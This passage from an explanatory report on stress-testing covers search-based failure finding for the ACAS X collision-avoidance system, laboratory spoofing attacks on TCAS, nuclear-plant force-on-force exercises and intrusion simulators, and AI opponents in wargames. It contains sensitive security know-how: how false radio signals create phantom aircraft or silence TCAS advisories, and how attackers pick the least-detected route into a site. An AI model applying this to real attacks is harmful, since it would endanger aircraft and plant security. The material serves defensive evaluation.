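The most important failure the search found involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, instructing one to climb and the other to descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In some encounters the search found, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and ACAS X instructed them all to hold the same vertical speed. They followed the instruction and flew towards one another without gaining any vertical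 separation. Under the pilot model, one of these paths was several billion times as likely as another three-aircraft failure the researchers described, in which one aircraft was caught between two others.

This result shows that the search can locate a serious flaw without guidance on where to look. However, the developers already knew about the flaw when the researchers reported it, and the teams for both ACAS X and TCAS were working on it.

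### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

The researchers next looked for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. Their program ran two copies of each encounter with the same seeds, one with each system. It received its bonus for a near collision in the ACAS X copy and an equal penalty for one in the TCAS copy. They then swapped the two systems to look for encounters in which only TCAS failed. Each search covered 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each.

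| Result | Near-collision paths, of 27,000 | Starting positions that produced them, of 2,700 |
|---|---|---|
| Only ACAS X fails | 28 | 10 |
| Only TCAS fails | 39 | 22 |

The second column of figures is the better guide, because several paths from one starting position may be variations of the same failure. ACAS X does better in both columns, but the counts are small. The large random simulations are stronger evidence for ACAS X. In them, it reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters.

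The paired search showed what the new design gives up. ACAS X often alerts later than TCAS, which spares pilots many unnecessary alerts. But in some encounters where an aircraft was climbing or descending very fast, TCAS prevented the near collision by acting earlier. TCAS, however, sometimes reversed its instructions as the aircraft crossed in altitude, and the pilots' delays turned each correction into another crossing.

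Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues reported their results to the ACAS X developers, who used them to assess the remaining risk. The results also became part of the certification case, and in September 2018 the US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard. The researchers do not name a design change that came directly from a failure they found. For several failures, they describe a trade-off instead. For example, ACAS X could act earlier against sudden manoeuvres, but it would then interrupt many more safe flights.

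### Failures that no design could have avoided

Maximising probability ranks the most far-fetched failures lower, but the search can still return failures in which the system did nothing wrong. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) ran the standard search on a simulation of two self-driving cars approaching two pedestrians at a crossing. In all 25 failures they asked for, the leading car had stopped well short of the crossing and a pedestrian then came too close to it. A pedestrian really could do that, but such failures give the car's designers nothing to fix.

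Their first remedy was to count a collision only if the car was at fault. They used a published set of driving rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which defines a safe distance and the proper response when a road user comes closer than that. A collision earns full reward only when the fraction of time steps in which the car responded improperly exceeds a threshold that the tester sets. In a test with one pedestrian, the standard reward mostly produced collisions in which the car had behaved properly. With the new reward, the car was at fault in every collision and usually responded improperly in more than a quarter of the time steps. In one collision, sensor errors led the car to drive into the pedestrian without stopping.

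This remedy can also lead to misjudgments. Under its rules, a response counts as improper only once a collision is imminent. A car that approached the crossing too fast and then braked correctly might therefore not be blamed, even though a more cautious design would have avoided the collision.

As a second remedy, Corso and colleagues rewarded variety by giving a failure a larger bonus the more its path differed from those already found. On the two-car test, the search again returned 25 failures. The pedestrian still caused fifteen of them, but in four the leading car failed to brake enough, and in six the second car came too close to the first.

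The paired comparison of ACAS X and TCAS also filters out encounters that no design could handle, because if TCAS handled an encounter safely, at least one design could. But it also filters out any failure the two systems share, so it would hide the three-aircraft flaw that both development teams were trying to fix.

Recent work has moved from finding the single likeliest path to learning the whole range of failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic examples, to generate sequences of sensor errors that make a car collide at a junction. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) then uses generated failures to build a driving program that avoids more of them. It also measures "coverage", or how much of the true variety of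 failures the generator reproduces. Measuring coverage requires a good sample of the true failures, which is easier to get for one junction with two cars than for national airspace. Both studies are about cars, and the published tests on full-size aircraft are still those from the ACAS X prototypes.

### An attacker who sends false signals

All these searches look for failures that arise by chance. Security researchers had long suspected that an attacker could also deceive TCAS deliberately, because it accepts radio messages without checking who sent them. Earlier attempts to demonstrate this had failed, largely because TCAS measures distance from the timing of radio replies, which is hard to fake. *On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) describes successful laboratory attacks on a TCAS unit certified for use in aircraft. The researchers made non-existent aircraft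 appear on its display and triggered resolution advisories against them. In another attack, they stopped the unit from issuing advisories at all.

The ACAS X searches could not have found a flaw of this kind, because the simulated sensors reported every aircraft that was present and no others. Adding ordinary sensor noise would have introduced small errors in an aircraft's position, but not reports of aircraft that did not exist.

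Even with false signals in the move set, the reward would steer the search away from the attack. Suppose the noise model gives each false reading a probability of one in a billion. Five in a row contribute about −104 to the total, compared with −8 for the first path in the earlier example, so the search would report almost any other failure first. But an attacker with the right equipment can send all five whenever a target is in range. The penalty should therefore depend on how difficult and expensive the signal is to send, not on how often it occurs by chance.

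The definition of failure would also have to change. A false advisory can make a pilot climb or descend abruptly when no other aircraft is nearby. The ACAS X objective would score that flight as safe, since no near collision occurred.

Software can search for such attacks once somebody has described the attacker. Longo and colleagues mention an earlier simulation of false signals sent to ACAS X, which estimated success rates of 44% to 79% and an average change in altitude of 590 feet. But that simulation had to assume that an attacker could send convincing signals. Nobody had yet shown that this was possible, and people had to work with real radios to find out.

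The US cybersecurity agency CISA covered both weaknesses in its January 2025 advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*. The document lists upgrading to ACAS X or fitting a newer transponder as a full remedy for the attack that switches off TCAS's own advisories, but it lists no remedy for the false aircraft. CISA judged both attacks unlikely outside a laboratory because they need very specific conditions. In 2024 Longo and colleagues expected ACAS X to enter service in the 2030s, with TCAS remaining in use for decades afterwards.

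On 1 March 2025, several aircraft approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received collision alerts about traffic that their pilots could not see. The alerts continued for about three hours, and three aircraft abandoned their landings. In *Unknown Target*, Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the events from public flight data and radio recordings. They argue that the pattern fits a deliberate attack, simpler than the 2024 attacks, and they reproduced its main effect on real transponders. They also propose a way to locate the transmitter from data that the affected aircraft already broadcast.

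Their experiments show that an attack could have caused the alerts, but the evidence that one did is much weaker. The FAA traced the interference to counter-drone equipment and, according to a letter from House Transportation Committee Democrats, found that the Secret Service had operated it outside agreed requirements. Senator Ted Cruz blamed improper testing by the Secret Service and the Navy, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns*. The Secret Service denied testing any drone systems in the area that day, according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. If the FAA is right, the false aircraft were accidental, but a simulator with perfect sensors could not have produced them.

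## Simulated intruders and live mock attacks at nuclear plants

The power-grid models let an attacker strike any unprotected component that the attack budget allows. At a nuclear plant, the attacker's main difficulty is reaching the equipment, and the defence plan consists of fences, sensors, locked doors and armed guards. US plants test that plan with force-on-force exercises, in which a trained team attacks the real site with simulated weapons. They also use a commercial simulator, in which software intruders attack a three-dimensional model of the site hundreds of times.

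Simulated and live attacks are both based on an official limit on the attacker. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US plants, sets a "design-basis threat" that describes the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their number, training, weapons and tactics. The details are classified. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, the threat excludes deliberate aircraft crashes, which the NRC considers beyond the responsibility of a private guard force. Human and simulated attackers therefore have many of the same options, and neither test would show what happens when a plane hits the reactor building.

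### People attacking a real plant

Until the end of 2025, the NRC planned and ran these exercises over two visits. On the first visit, inspectors toured the site, studied the defence plan and used a mock-up to talk through possible attacks. Serving members of US Special Operations Command helped them write scenarios aimed at suspected weak points. The mock attackers then had two weeks to rehearse, and the plant could object to anything it thought unrealistic or beyond the design-basis threat.

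On the second visit, the attackers try to reach a *target set*, the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose spent fuel. Both sides carry weapons that fire blanks and laser pulses, and sensors on their bodies register hits. Meanwhile, a separate squad of guards protects the plant. The defenders know that an attack will come within several hours, but not what form it will take.

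The NRC called an exercise effective if the guards saved the target set, marginal if the attackers disabled part of it, and ineffective if they disabled all of it. An exercise was indeterminate if something badly skewed the result, which could happen even when the guards won, if they used tactics that were not in the defence plan.

The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* describes the exercises as the most realistic evaluation of a guard force short of a real terrorist attack. But the exercises are expensive, and each one tests a single attack.

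### The weakest path into an invented site

Software can compare far more attacks than live exercises can, starting with the routes an intruder might take. The calculation depends on *timely detection*, which means that a sensor counts only if, once it detects the intruders, they still need more time to finish than the guards need to arrive.

Suppose a site has one target, a pump room, and its guards need 150 seconds to respond to an alarm. Intruders can come through the yard or over the roof.

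| Path | Sensor | Chance of detection | Delay still ahead | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | Fence | 0.5 | 290 s | Yes |
| Yard | Outer door | 0.8 | 190 s | Yes |
| Yard | Pump-room door | 0.95 | 40 s | No |
| Roof | Roof edge | 0.3 | 240 s | Yes |
| Roof | Hatch | 0.6 | 170 s | Yes |
| Roof | Pump-room door | 0.95 | 40 s | No |

The best sensor on the site does not help on either path because it raises the alarm too late. The *probability of interruption*, *P*ᵢ, is the chance that at least one sensor detects the intruders in time. For the yard it is 1 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.90.

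The guards then have to win the fight. If their chance of doing so, the *probability of neutralization*, is 0.8, the plan's effectiveness against this path is 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72. For the roof path, *P*ᵢ is 1 − (0.7 × 0.4) = 0.72 and the effectiveness is 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.576. The search reports the roof path, because a capable attacker would choose it.

Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process*, warn analysts not to average the results of different attacks. The average here, 0.648, would make the site look safer than it is against an attacker who thinks to use the roof.

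The calculation also helps an owner choose repairs. A taller fence in front of the first sensor would not help, since nobody would know the intruders were there while they climbed it. A stronger pump-room door that took another 120 seconds to break would leave 160 seconds of delay after its sensor, so that sensor would count and the effectiveness against the roof path would rise to about 0.79. But if the guards took 180 seconds to respond instead of 150, the hatch sensor would stop counting and the figure would fall to 0.24.

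The example leaves out two factors in Byrum and colleagues' formula: the chance that the alarm reaches the guards in time and the chance that they respond as planned. If each were 0.95, the yard's *P*ᵢ would fall from 0.90 to about 0.81. The multiplication also assumes that the sensors fail independently, but an insider who switched off the alarm system would defeat all of them at once.

### Simulating the fight

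The crudest part of the example is the fixed 0.8 chance of winning. Guards alerted when intruders cross the fence have more time to take up positions than guards alerted when intruders open the hatch. Byrum and colleagues therefore recommend simulating the whole attack, so that the moment of detection varies between runs and each fight develops from that moment.

In 1989 the US Department of Energy released a program that listed the ten paths on which intruders were least likely to be interrupted and used a simple mathematical model for the fight. Users found that model too crude, and from about 1992 they turned to military simulations in which people at computers controlled the fighters on both sides, so a ten-minute attack took at least ten minutes to play. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the department had to consider attacks too large to play this way, and it looked for simulations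 that could run without human players. The people whom software replaced here were already playing inside a simulation.

US nuclear companies now typically use one of two commercial products, AVERT from ARES Security or Simajin from RhinoCorps. *A Comparison of Data from Physical Security Simulation Tools* (Prescott, Christian and St Germain, 2025) describes how they work. In both, the user builds a model of the site, gives each wall and door a delay time, and specifies the attackers, guards and targets. The attackers and guards are agents, as in the naval simulations, and chance affects each run. The main result is the percentage of runs in which the guards stop the attack.

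AVERT can plan the attackers' route itself. It looks for the path that minimizes time, exposure to detection, exposure to gunfire, or a combination of these, and the attackers can choose a new route during the fight. Simajin's agents receive general tasks and work out how to move, take cover and cooperate.

People still do much of the planning. Byrum and colleagues stress that a path is only a way of reaching the target, and that a full scenario also covers weapons, tools, diversions and perhaps help from an insider. They mention human red teams as one way to develop these scenarios and say the work does not generally need software.

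### What the exercise record can show

By 1998, the NRC's first programme of live tests had covered 57 of the 68 US plants then operating. The mock attackers achieved their objective at 27 of the 57 (47%), even though the plants had strengthened their security beforehand. This account comes from *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) by Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

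The NRC began a redesigned programme in late 2004 and carried out 136 inspections through 2010, typically with three mock attacks each. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2012 that the attackers had disabled a complete target set in simulation ten times, or in about one of every 40 attacks.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 gives the latest figures. That year 18 inspections, one of them at a nuclear fuel facility, included 33 completed exercises. Thirty were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. The NRC cancelled three more, two because of bad weather and one because government funding had lapsed. From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with no more than two in any year.

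Two losses in 33 exercises is a higher rate than one in 40, but the numbers are too small to show that performance declined, and 2024 had no ineffective exercises. Lyman accepts that the much larger improvement since the 1990s is real, but he writes that 5% to 10% of plants still fail each year. That is plausible as an average, though the NRC recorded no failures in 2020 or 2024.

The record is much weaker evidence about any single plant. If the invented site's guards really had a 0.72 chance of defeating each attack, they would pass two independent exercises about 52% of the time. An owner who saw two passes could easily conclude that the plan was sound. Measuring such a probability at one site would take far more live exercises than anyone could afford, which is the strongest argument for adding a simulator.

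### Where simulation helps and where it needs people

Byrum and colleagues, of Sandia National Laboratories and the NRC, assessed simulation tools as a class in March 2025. The first advantage they cite is that simulation can run many attacks. Building the model is expensive, but each further simulated attack costs little and does not interrupt the plant's work or require a second squad of guards. They recommend several hundred runs of each scenario. With 500 runs, an estimated effectiveness of 0.72 has a typical sampling error of about two percentage points.

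Simulation can also cover attacks too dangerous to stage, such as those with real explosions or chemical releases, and attacks more severe than the design-basis threat. It avoids some artificial features of exercises, such as time-outs, advance notice, and heavy laser gunfire that does little to keep people pinned down. Designers can test a plant before it is built, and owners can move guards and sensors around in the model before spending money. By varying the inputs, analysts can find which matter most. A simulation sometimes shows that intruders are least likely to be interrupted on a route nobody had identified.

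But the program needs an accurate model of the site. Byrum and colleagues want the model to include climbable pipes, tunnels, the construction of each wall, and the guards' positions on every shift. They also want routes through high-radiation areas included, because attackers may not care about illness that comes later. If nobody gives the analysts the plans of an underground passage, no tool can find a route through it, though a person walking the site might notice the passage. Simplification can also hide a flaw. If the modeller represents a whole stretch of perimeter as a line with one detection probability, the search cannot discover that a particular sensor is weak.

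Uncertain input data are a further problem. Byrum and colleagues prefer results from physical tests and treat manufacturers' figures only as a starting point. In one of their illustrative examples, a sensor misses two of 20 test intrusions. Their method gives a best estimate of 0.86 for the probability that the sensor detects an intruder, with a range from 0.67 to 0.98. Another hundred physical tests would narrow that range, but ten thousand simulated attacks would not. Byrum and colleagues also warn that poor data can produce false findings that misdirect the security budget.

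Simulation software also needs validation, which means checking how closely it matches the real world for a particular use. Government accreditation may cover only some of a tool's functions, and it can change between versions. One program, Dante, has partial accreditation for simulating combat. An owner therefore has to check that the accreditation covers the calculation they rely on, in the plant's installed version.

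Byrum and colleagues conclude that simulation alone cannot substitute for force-on-force exercises or smaller physical tests, which include nearly everything present in a real attack. Exercises are often the only way to discover poor training, weak skills or fatigue. They also show whether guards communicate clearly under stress, tell colleagues from attackers, and cope when the main radio system fails. The NRC reports that observers at its own inspections advised plants on how guards should move and identify targets to avoid shooting one another.

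Live tests also supply the simulator's inputs, such as how long guards take to collect equipment and reach their posts. Some organisations adjust their inputs until the simulation reproduces what happened in an exercise. Byrum and colleagues object to this because a model tuned this way will match the exercise even if it is wrong about every other attack.

This is the judgment of specialists, not a direct comparison of a human team and a simulator at the same site. Their case for live exercises is still persuasive, because a simulator cannot reveal that guards are badly trained if it takes their skill as an input.

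### Two simulators at one plant

In 2025, Prescott and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory tested whether AVERT and Simajin produce the same results. A nuclear company shared its AVERT results for one plant, and RhinoCorps modelled similar attacks in Simajin. In seven of eight scenarios, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often the guards won. The results did differ in the eighth, which could be explained by a difference in defence strategy between the two models.

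This agreement is weaker than it looks. A test that finds no difference between two results does not prove that they are equal, although the researchers treat it as strong evidence that they are. The plant's defences were also so effective in the models that few scenarios produced enough successful attacks to study, and two simulators could give similar results for a strong plan but different results for a weak one.

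The researchers then compared the timing of events in one scenario. None of the times matched at first, when RhinoCorps's modellers followed their usual practices. The modellers then adjusted the Simajin model to follow the AVERT attack more closely, but the times at which the attackers reached their targets still differed by an average of 49 seconds. At the invented site, if intruders needed 49 seconds less after the hatch, the hatch sensor would no longer count towards the plan's effectiveness, which would fall from 0.576 to 0.24.

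The modellers made different choices about matters such as taking cover and standing back from explosions, and the industry has no standard for many of these choices. Prescott and colleagues do not say that either tool is wrong. Even perfect agreement would not show that the tools were right, because both could use the same mistaken figure for how often a guard's shot hits.

Timing matters to the laboratory because it wants to use these results to reduce guard numbers. Physical security accounts for about 10% of a US plant's operation and maintenance budget. The laboratory's method removes the guard post that contributes least in the simulated attacks, then reruns the attacks with a model of the reactor's response. It repeats this until the chance of core damage rises above its starting level. On a hypothetical plant, the method removed up to four posts without reducing the modelled protection,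 though the researchers caution that real plants are more complex. A post that contributes little in the simulation may also protect against an attack that nobody has modelled.

### The 2026 decision on who runs the exercises

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided that the agency would stop running live exercises itself. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the memo that records the decision, sets out the timetable. In the 2026–2028 inspection cycle, the NRC will run one exercise at each plant and inspect another that the plant runs. After that, it will only observe a single plant-run exercise.

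The commissioners' decision changes who organises the mock attacks, but human guards will still fight human attackers. The commissioners did not replace the exercises with AVERT, Simajin or any other program, so their decision is not evidence that software can do a red team's work.

The NRC's staff had recommended two NRC-run exercises per inspection (King, 2026, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*). King argued that a single exercise may end quickly, involve few of the guards or test only a narrow line of attack. The commissioners chose one observed exercise instead (Nuclear News, 2026, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*).

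They did accept two of King's other proposals for the current cycle. Plants may take a larger part in writing the scenarios, and the NRC will describe results as weaknesses to correct. King wanted to drop the labels "effective" and "ineffective" because they had encouraged a win-or-lose attitude and disputes over planning, and because time-outs and other artificial conditions can distort the outcome. The whole package responded to a May 2025 presidential order that told the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants. Safford's memo cites that order and feedback from outside groups but does not explain why observing one exercise would be enough.

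The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had asked for the change in July 2025, when it urged the NRC to end NRC-led exercises and let plants run their own, with a focus on credible threats and tactics. Industry representatives argued that the NRC already had enough opportunities to evaluate defence plans, and that a greater role for plants would put the emphasis on improvement. In a background paper, the NRC says that plants' security has improved substantially over two decades, but that inspectors keep finding deficiencies in live exercises, despite many earlier inspections, and that some weaknesses are hard to see in written plans.

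The Union of Concerned Scientists objected within days. In its statement *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compared the future exercises to professional wrestling and said they created an unacceptable potential for conflicts of interest. A plant operator that designs its own test has a reason to choose an attack it can defeat. In September, Lyman added that the industry had made much the same proposal before the 2001 attacks and called the new policy "legally dubious". A 2005 law requires the NRC to conduct security evaluations, including force-on-force exercises, at least every three years and to limit conflicts of interest.

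The NRC has guarded against such conflicts by using a separate mock adversary force, standard laser equipment and scenarios written by its own inspectors. It does not apply these safeguards when it only observes a plant's exercise. This supports Lyman's objection, although the old arrangement was not fully independent either. Industry organisations manage the mock attackers under NRC oversight, and in 2004 congressional auditors questioned the decision to have a company that guarded many of the plants run the force.

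Independence matters just as much in a simulation, because the person who sets the guards' accuracy or the strength of a door may have a stake in the result. An outside reviewer could at least rerun the owner's model with different figures, which is much cheaper than staging another live attack.

The NRC staff also plan to use a scoring system that limits how many features of the design-basis threat the live attackers can combine in one scenario. They plan to stop live tests of some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow openings in a security boundary. King argues that these changes will make exercises more realistic and that other inspections will cover the omitted routes. A simulator could also include those routes, but someone would have to estimate how easily a person gets through, without a live test to check the estimate.

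The current cycle offers a way to test Lyman's main objection, since each plant will face both an NRC-run exercise and one it runs itself. If the attackers won noticeably more often in the NRC-run exercises, that would suggest the plants were setting themselves easier tests. King's proposal would make this comparison harder, because the NRC would no longer make the formal findings of success or failure that it has reported to Congress each year.

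## AI opponents in wargames that test war plans

The mock attackers at a nuclear plant have to reach particular equipment, and the guards know roughly when they will come. An enemy commander has far more freedom, and can choose when a war starts, what to attack, and whether to fight the kind of war the plan assumes. Military staffs test plans against such choices in wargames. One group plays Blue, the side whose plan is being tested, and another plays Red, the enemy. A control group runs the game and decides what each move achieves, which wargamers call *adjudication*. Software can now play Red, and some of it can also adjudicate. A 2002 US exercise shows what a capable human Red commander can do to a plan, and how much trouble that causes the people running the game.

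### Millennium Challenge 2002

US Joint Forces Command ran the Millennium Challenge wargame from 24 July to 15 August 2002. It cost $250 million, involved about 13,500 service members and linked 42 computer models to live troops at nine sites. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, its purpose was to assess "Rapid Decisive Operations", a concept for winning wars quickly with better information and closely coordinated attacks. The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led a Blue team of 350 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led a Red team of 90 and played a rogue commander who controlled more than half of a country whose weak government had US support.

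Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, explained how Red prepared. Blue could intercept radio and telephone traffic, so Red sent its most sensitive orders by courier and directed aircraft with flashing lights from control towers. On 26 July Red rehearsed an air attack over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and saw no reaction from Blue. Blue had already issued an ultimatum that expired the next day. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack whatever he did, so he struck first.

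In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) reconstructed Red's attack on the fleet from interviews with senior officials. Red fired missiles from ground launchers, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. Within about ten minutes, Red had sunk 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier.

### Moves the exercise could not handle

The control group then had to decide how many of those ships to count as lost. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare reviewed the hits and judged the losses heavy. The control group counted four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, the group had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise".

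Control also refused or restricted several of Red's other moves, often because the exercise had no way to process them.

| Red's move | Control's reason for blocking it |
|---|---|
| Lay mines and fire missiles from merchant ships while Blue's forces were arriving | Blue could not revise its orders before the exercise began |
| Shoot down a transport aircraft | The computer running Blue's deployment lacked the memory to stop or change it |
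| Obscure the link between the rogue commander and his government | Too few people were available to play Blue's civilian agencies |
| Use nerve agent if Blue invaded the mainland | It did not fit the commander's "persona"; later, that Blue's response would need a higher secrecy level |

Red's terrorist groups carried out attacks, nine of them successful in Blue's area of operations, but Van Riper found that most had no measurable effect because the game's controllers did not adjudicate them. The break-ins at the warehouse switchroom likewise succeeded but scored zero.

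From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper, who stopped commanding. Control had Red switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four islands, control scripted a surrender on two. Blue could not find the Red commander, so control supplied his location every day until his planned death on 9 August. Zenko writes that neither side could attack at night, but the messages reproduced in Van Riper's report include a version of the rules under which only Blue could start a fight on land.

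Joint Forces Command later admitted in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that it had constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted".

### The organisers' defence

General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, and Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, answered the criticism at a Pentagon press conference, recorded in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Kernan said that Van Riper had treated Millennium Challenge as an exercise to win, when it was an experiment to test new concepts on a timetable. The large transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing area with chemicals, a real force would have waited or landed elsewhere, but the live troops in the experiment could have done neither.

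Kernan also argued that the fleet was sunk partly because of how the simulation was set up. The live ships had to stay in training lanes close to shore, and the software moved their simulated counterparts to match, which put the simulated fleet within easy reach of Red. The simulated ships' defences kept firing at commercial traffic, so the staff had switched some of them off. The Navy complained that it never fights under those conditions.

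The timetable was a good reason to stop a move that would have left thousands of troops waiting, but it doesn't make the later results a test of the concept. Van Riper thought they were usable only as training. Kernan's point about the ships is stronger, because it means the attack may have been partly a false find. Van Riper's own report mentions another modelling fault, which prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from Red's aircraft. When the naval expert removed every hit by those air-launched missiles, Blue lost only one ship fewer. That correction still leaves the ships near the shore, so settling the question would require rerunning the attack with the fleet over the horizon and all its defences working. Kernan told reporters that he would rather run such experiments in simulation, where the staff can reset the game.

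Wherever the ships were, Blue's staff did not know that Red was about to strike, even though they were using a new method of analysing intelligence that was supposed to reveal the enemy's intentions. Cash, who could see both sides, watched the attack coming and wondered why Blue had not noticed. He said the method had "obviously" failed, and Kernan did not recommend adopting it. Red had exposed a real weakness in the concept before control took over its decisions.

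### What happened to human red teams for US war plans

Cash also complained that people confuse an opposing force, which fights Blue in the game, with a red team, which looks for flaws in an idea from the day somebody writes it down. Since then, the US military has let much of its red teaming lapse. In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, Gerber (2026) describes this decline from past experience on the red team at US Central Command, which plans for wars in the Middle East.

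In 2004, the year after the invasion of Iraq, the Army opened a school to teach planners to recognise bias and challenge assumptions. Within a decade, many of the military's major commands had adopted similar methods. The school closed in 2021 without a designated successor. Many commands kept "red cells" to imitate the enemy but disbanded the standing teams that questioned the commands' own reasoning. Gerber blames time pressure, limited resources and a dislike of being challenged.

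In 2013 Central Command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. Gerber's red team disputed both assumptions. The Afghan government fell in August 2021, and Assad held on until December 2024. The planners accepted that the red team might be right, but they had no process for writing a contingency plan without an order, and nobody required them to show the alternatives to the commander.

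Gerber argues that more wargaming would not fill the gap. A wargame tests a plan against an adversary's moves, and a plan can do well in one while resting on a false belief about an ally's army. If a game's designers assume that Afghan units will stay and fight, even a better Red player will face units that do. An AI opponent therefore takes over the work of the red cells, which many commands kept. To fill the gap, Gerber proposes that planners audit their assumptions at each review and write down why they set aside a red team's findings.

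### An opponent that searches a fixed simulator

One kind of AI opponent plays inside an existing computer wargame. The simulator determines which orders are legal and what they do, and the program looks for good ones. A game-theoretic agent also takes into account that Blue is choosing its moves with Red in mind. In outline, it repeats these steps:

1. It reads what Red's units can currently see, and estimates where Blue's hidden units might be.
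2. It considers the orders that the simulator allows, along with Blue's likely replies and Red's answers to them.
3. It chooses the order, or the random mixture of orders, that does best against a Blue player who is also choosing well.
4. The simulator works out the results, and the agent starts again from the new position.

The random mixture matters because a predictable attacker is easy to avoid. Suppose Blue must send ten ships by a northern or a southern route, and Red can ambush only one route. The table shows how many ships Red sinks.

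| | Blue goes north | Blue goes south |
|---|---|---|
| **Red waits in the north** | 6 | 0 |
| **Red waits in the south** | 0 | 4 |

If Blue always takes the southern route because an ambush there does less damage, Red can wait there and sink four ships every time. If Red waits in the north with probability *q* and in the south otherwise, Blue loses an average of 6*q* ships by going north and 4(1 − *q*) by going south. These are equal when *q* is 0.4, so Blue then loses 2.4 ships on average on either route. By the same reasoning, Blue can hold its average losses to 2.4 ships by going north 40% of the time. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

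The evolutionary searches of the anchorage looked for the best attack on a fixed patrol. This calculation also shows how Blue should vary its plan. But Red might do better by mining the harbour before the convoy sails, an option missing from the table.

The US Marine Corps is testing an agent of this kind against people in a tournament that runs from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027 (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*). The players are service members, government civilians and defence contractors who applied to take part. They compete online in Command Professional Edition, a commercial simulator, in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The company Strategy Robot built the AI opponent, and Marine Corps officials say it adapts its strategy during the game instead of following a script. The tournament has only just begun,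 so there are no results yet.

If the AI wins most of its games, that will be good evidence that it can play this simulator better than the people who entered. It will be much weaker evidence that the AI can replace a red team, because the human players can give only the orders that the software accepts. The organisers could learn more by asking players to write down every order they wanted to give but couldn't, since a player like Van Riper might have wanted to give many such orders.

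The score an agent optimizes can also rule out unusual attacks. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) describes a test on 50 scenarios in which a program keeps Blue's plan fixed and generates Red responses to it. One version draws eight candidates and keeps the one with the highest quality score, while another also weighs how well the plan fits military doctrine. One of the checks scores plans on criteria such as sustainment, risk mitigation and a balance of different forces. A mass attack by explosive speedboats would probably score badly on all of these. Bell told Zenko that Van Riper's attack worked because it was "a-doctrinal", so a search that favours doctrine could discard the attack Blue most needs to see.

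### An opponent that writes its moves

A large language model can play Red without a list of legal orders. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Shall We Play a Game?*, call such games open-ended: players describe their moves in ordinary language, and adjudicators propose the outcomes. A turn goes like this:

1. The organisers give the model a written account of the situation, its role and sometimes a goal.
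2. The model writes Red's move in words.
3. Blue, which may be a person or another model, writes its own move.
4. An adjudicator decides whether each move is possible and what it achieves. The adjudicator may be a person, a model, or a person who corrects a model's draft.
5. The organisers add the result to the account of the situation, and the next turn begins.

In the warehouse example, the search could not bribe the guard because nobody had put bribery in the move set. A language model can propose a bribe without anyone listing it first, but an adjudicator then has to decide whether the guard accepts. If the adjudicator assumes that guards are honest, the test misses a real flaw, and if it assumes that they are all corrupt, every warehouse fails. Open-ended moves can expose many flaws that a fixed simulator leaves out, but the difficulty shifts from listing the moves to judging their outcomes.

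Small differences in judgement add up over a game. Suppose a Red plan needs three separate rulings to go its way. The plan will succeed 51% of the time under an adjudicator who gives each ruling a probability of 0.8, and 12.5% of the time under one who gives each a probability of 0.5. A thousand runs would give either figure to within a percentage point or two, but would not show which adjudicator was right.

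Human control groups have the same problem, as Millennium Challenge showed, and have developed ways to deal with it. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes applying traditional adjudication practices to AI judges. Automatic judges also decide the results when software attacks an AI system's safeguards, but they usually only have to recognise a forbidden answer, not predict a battle.

### How language models play compared with experts

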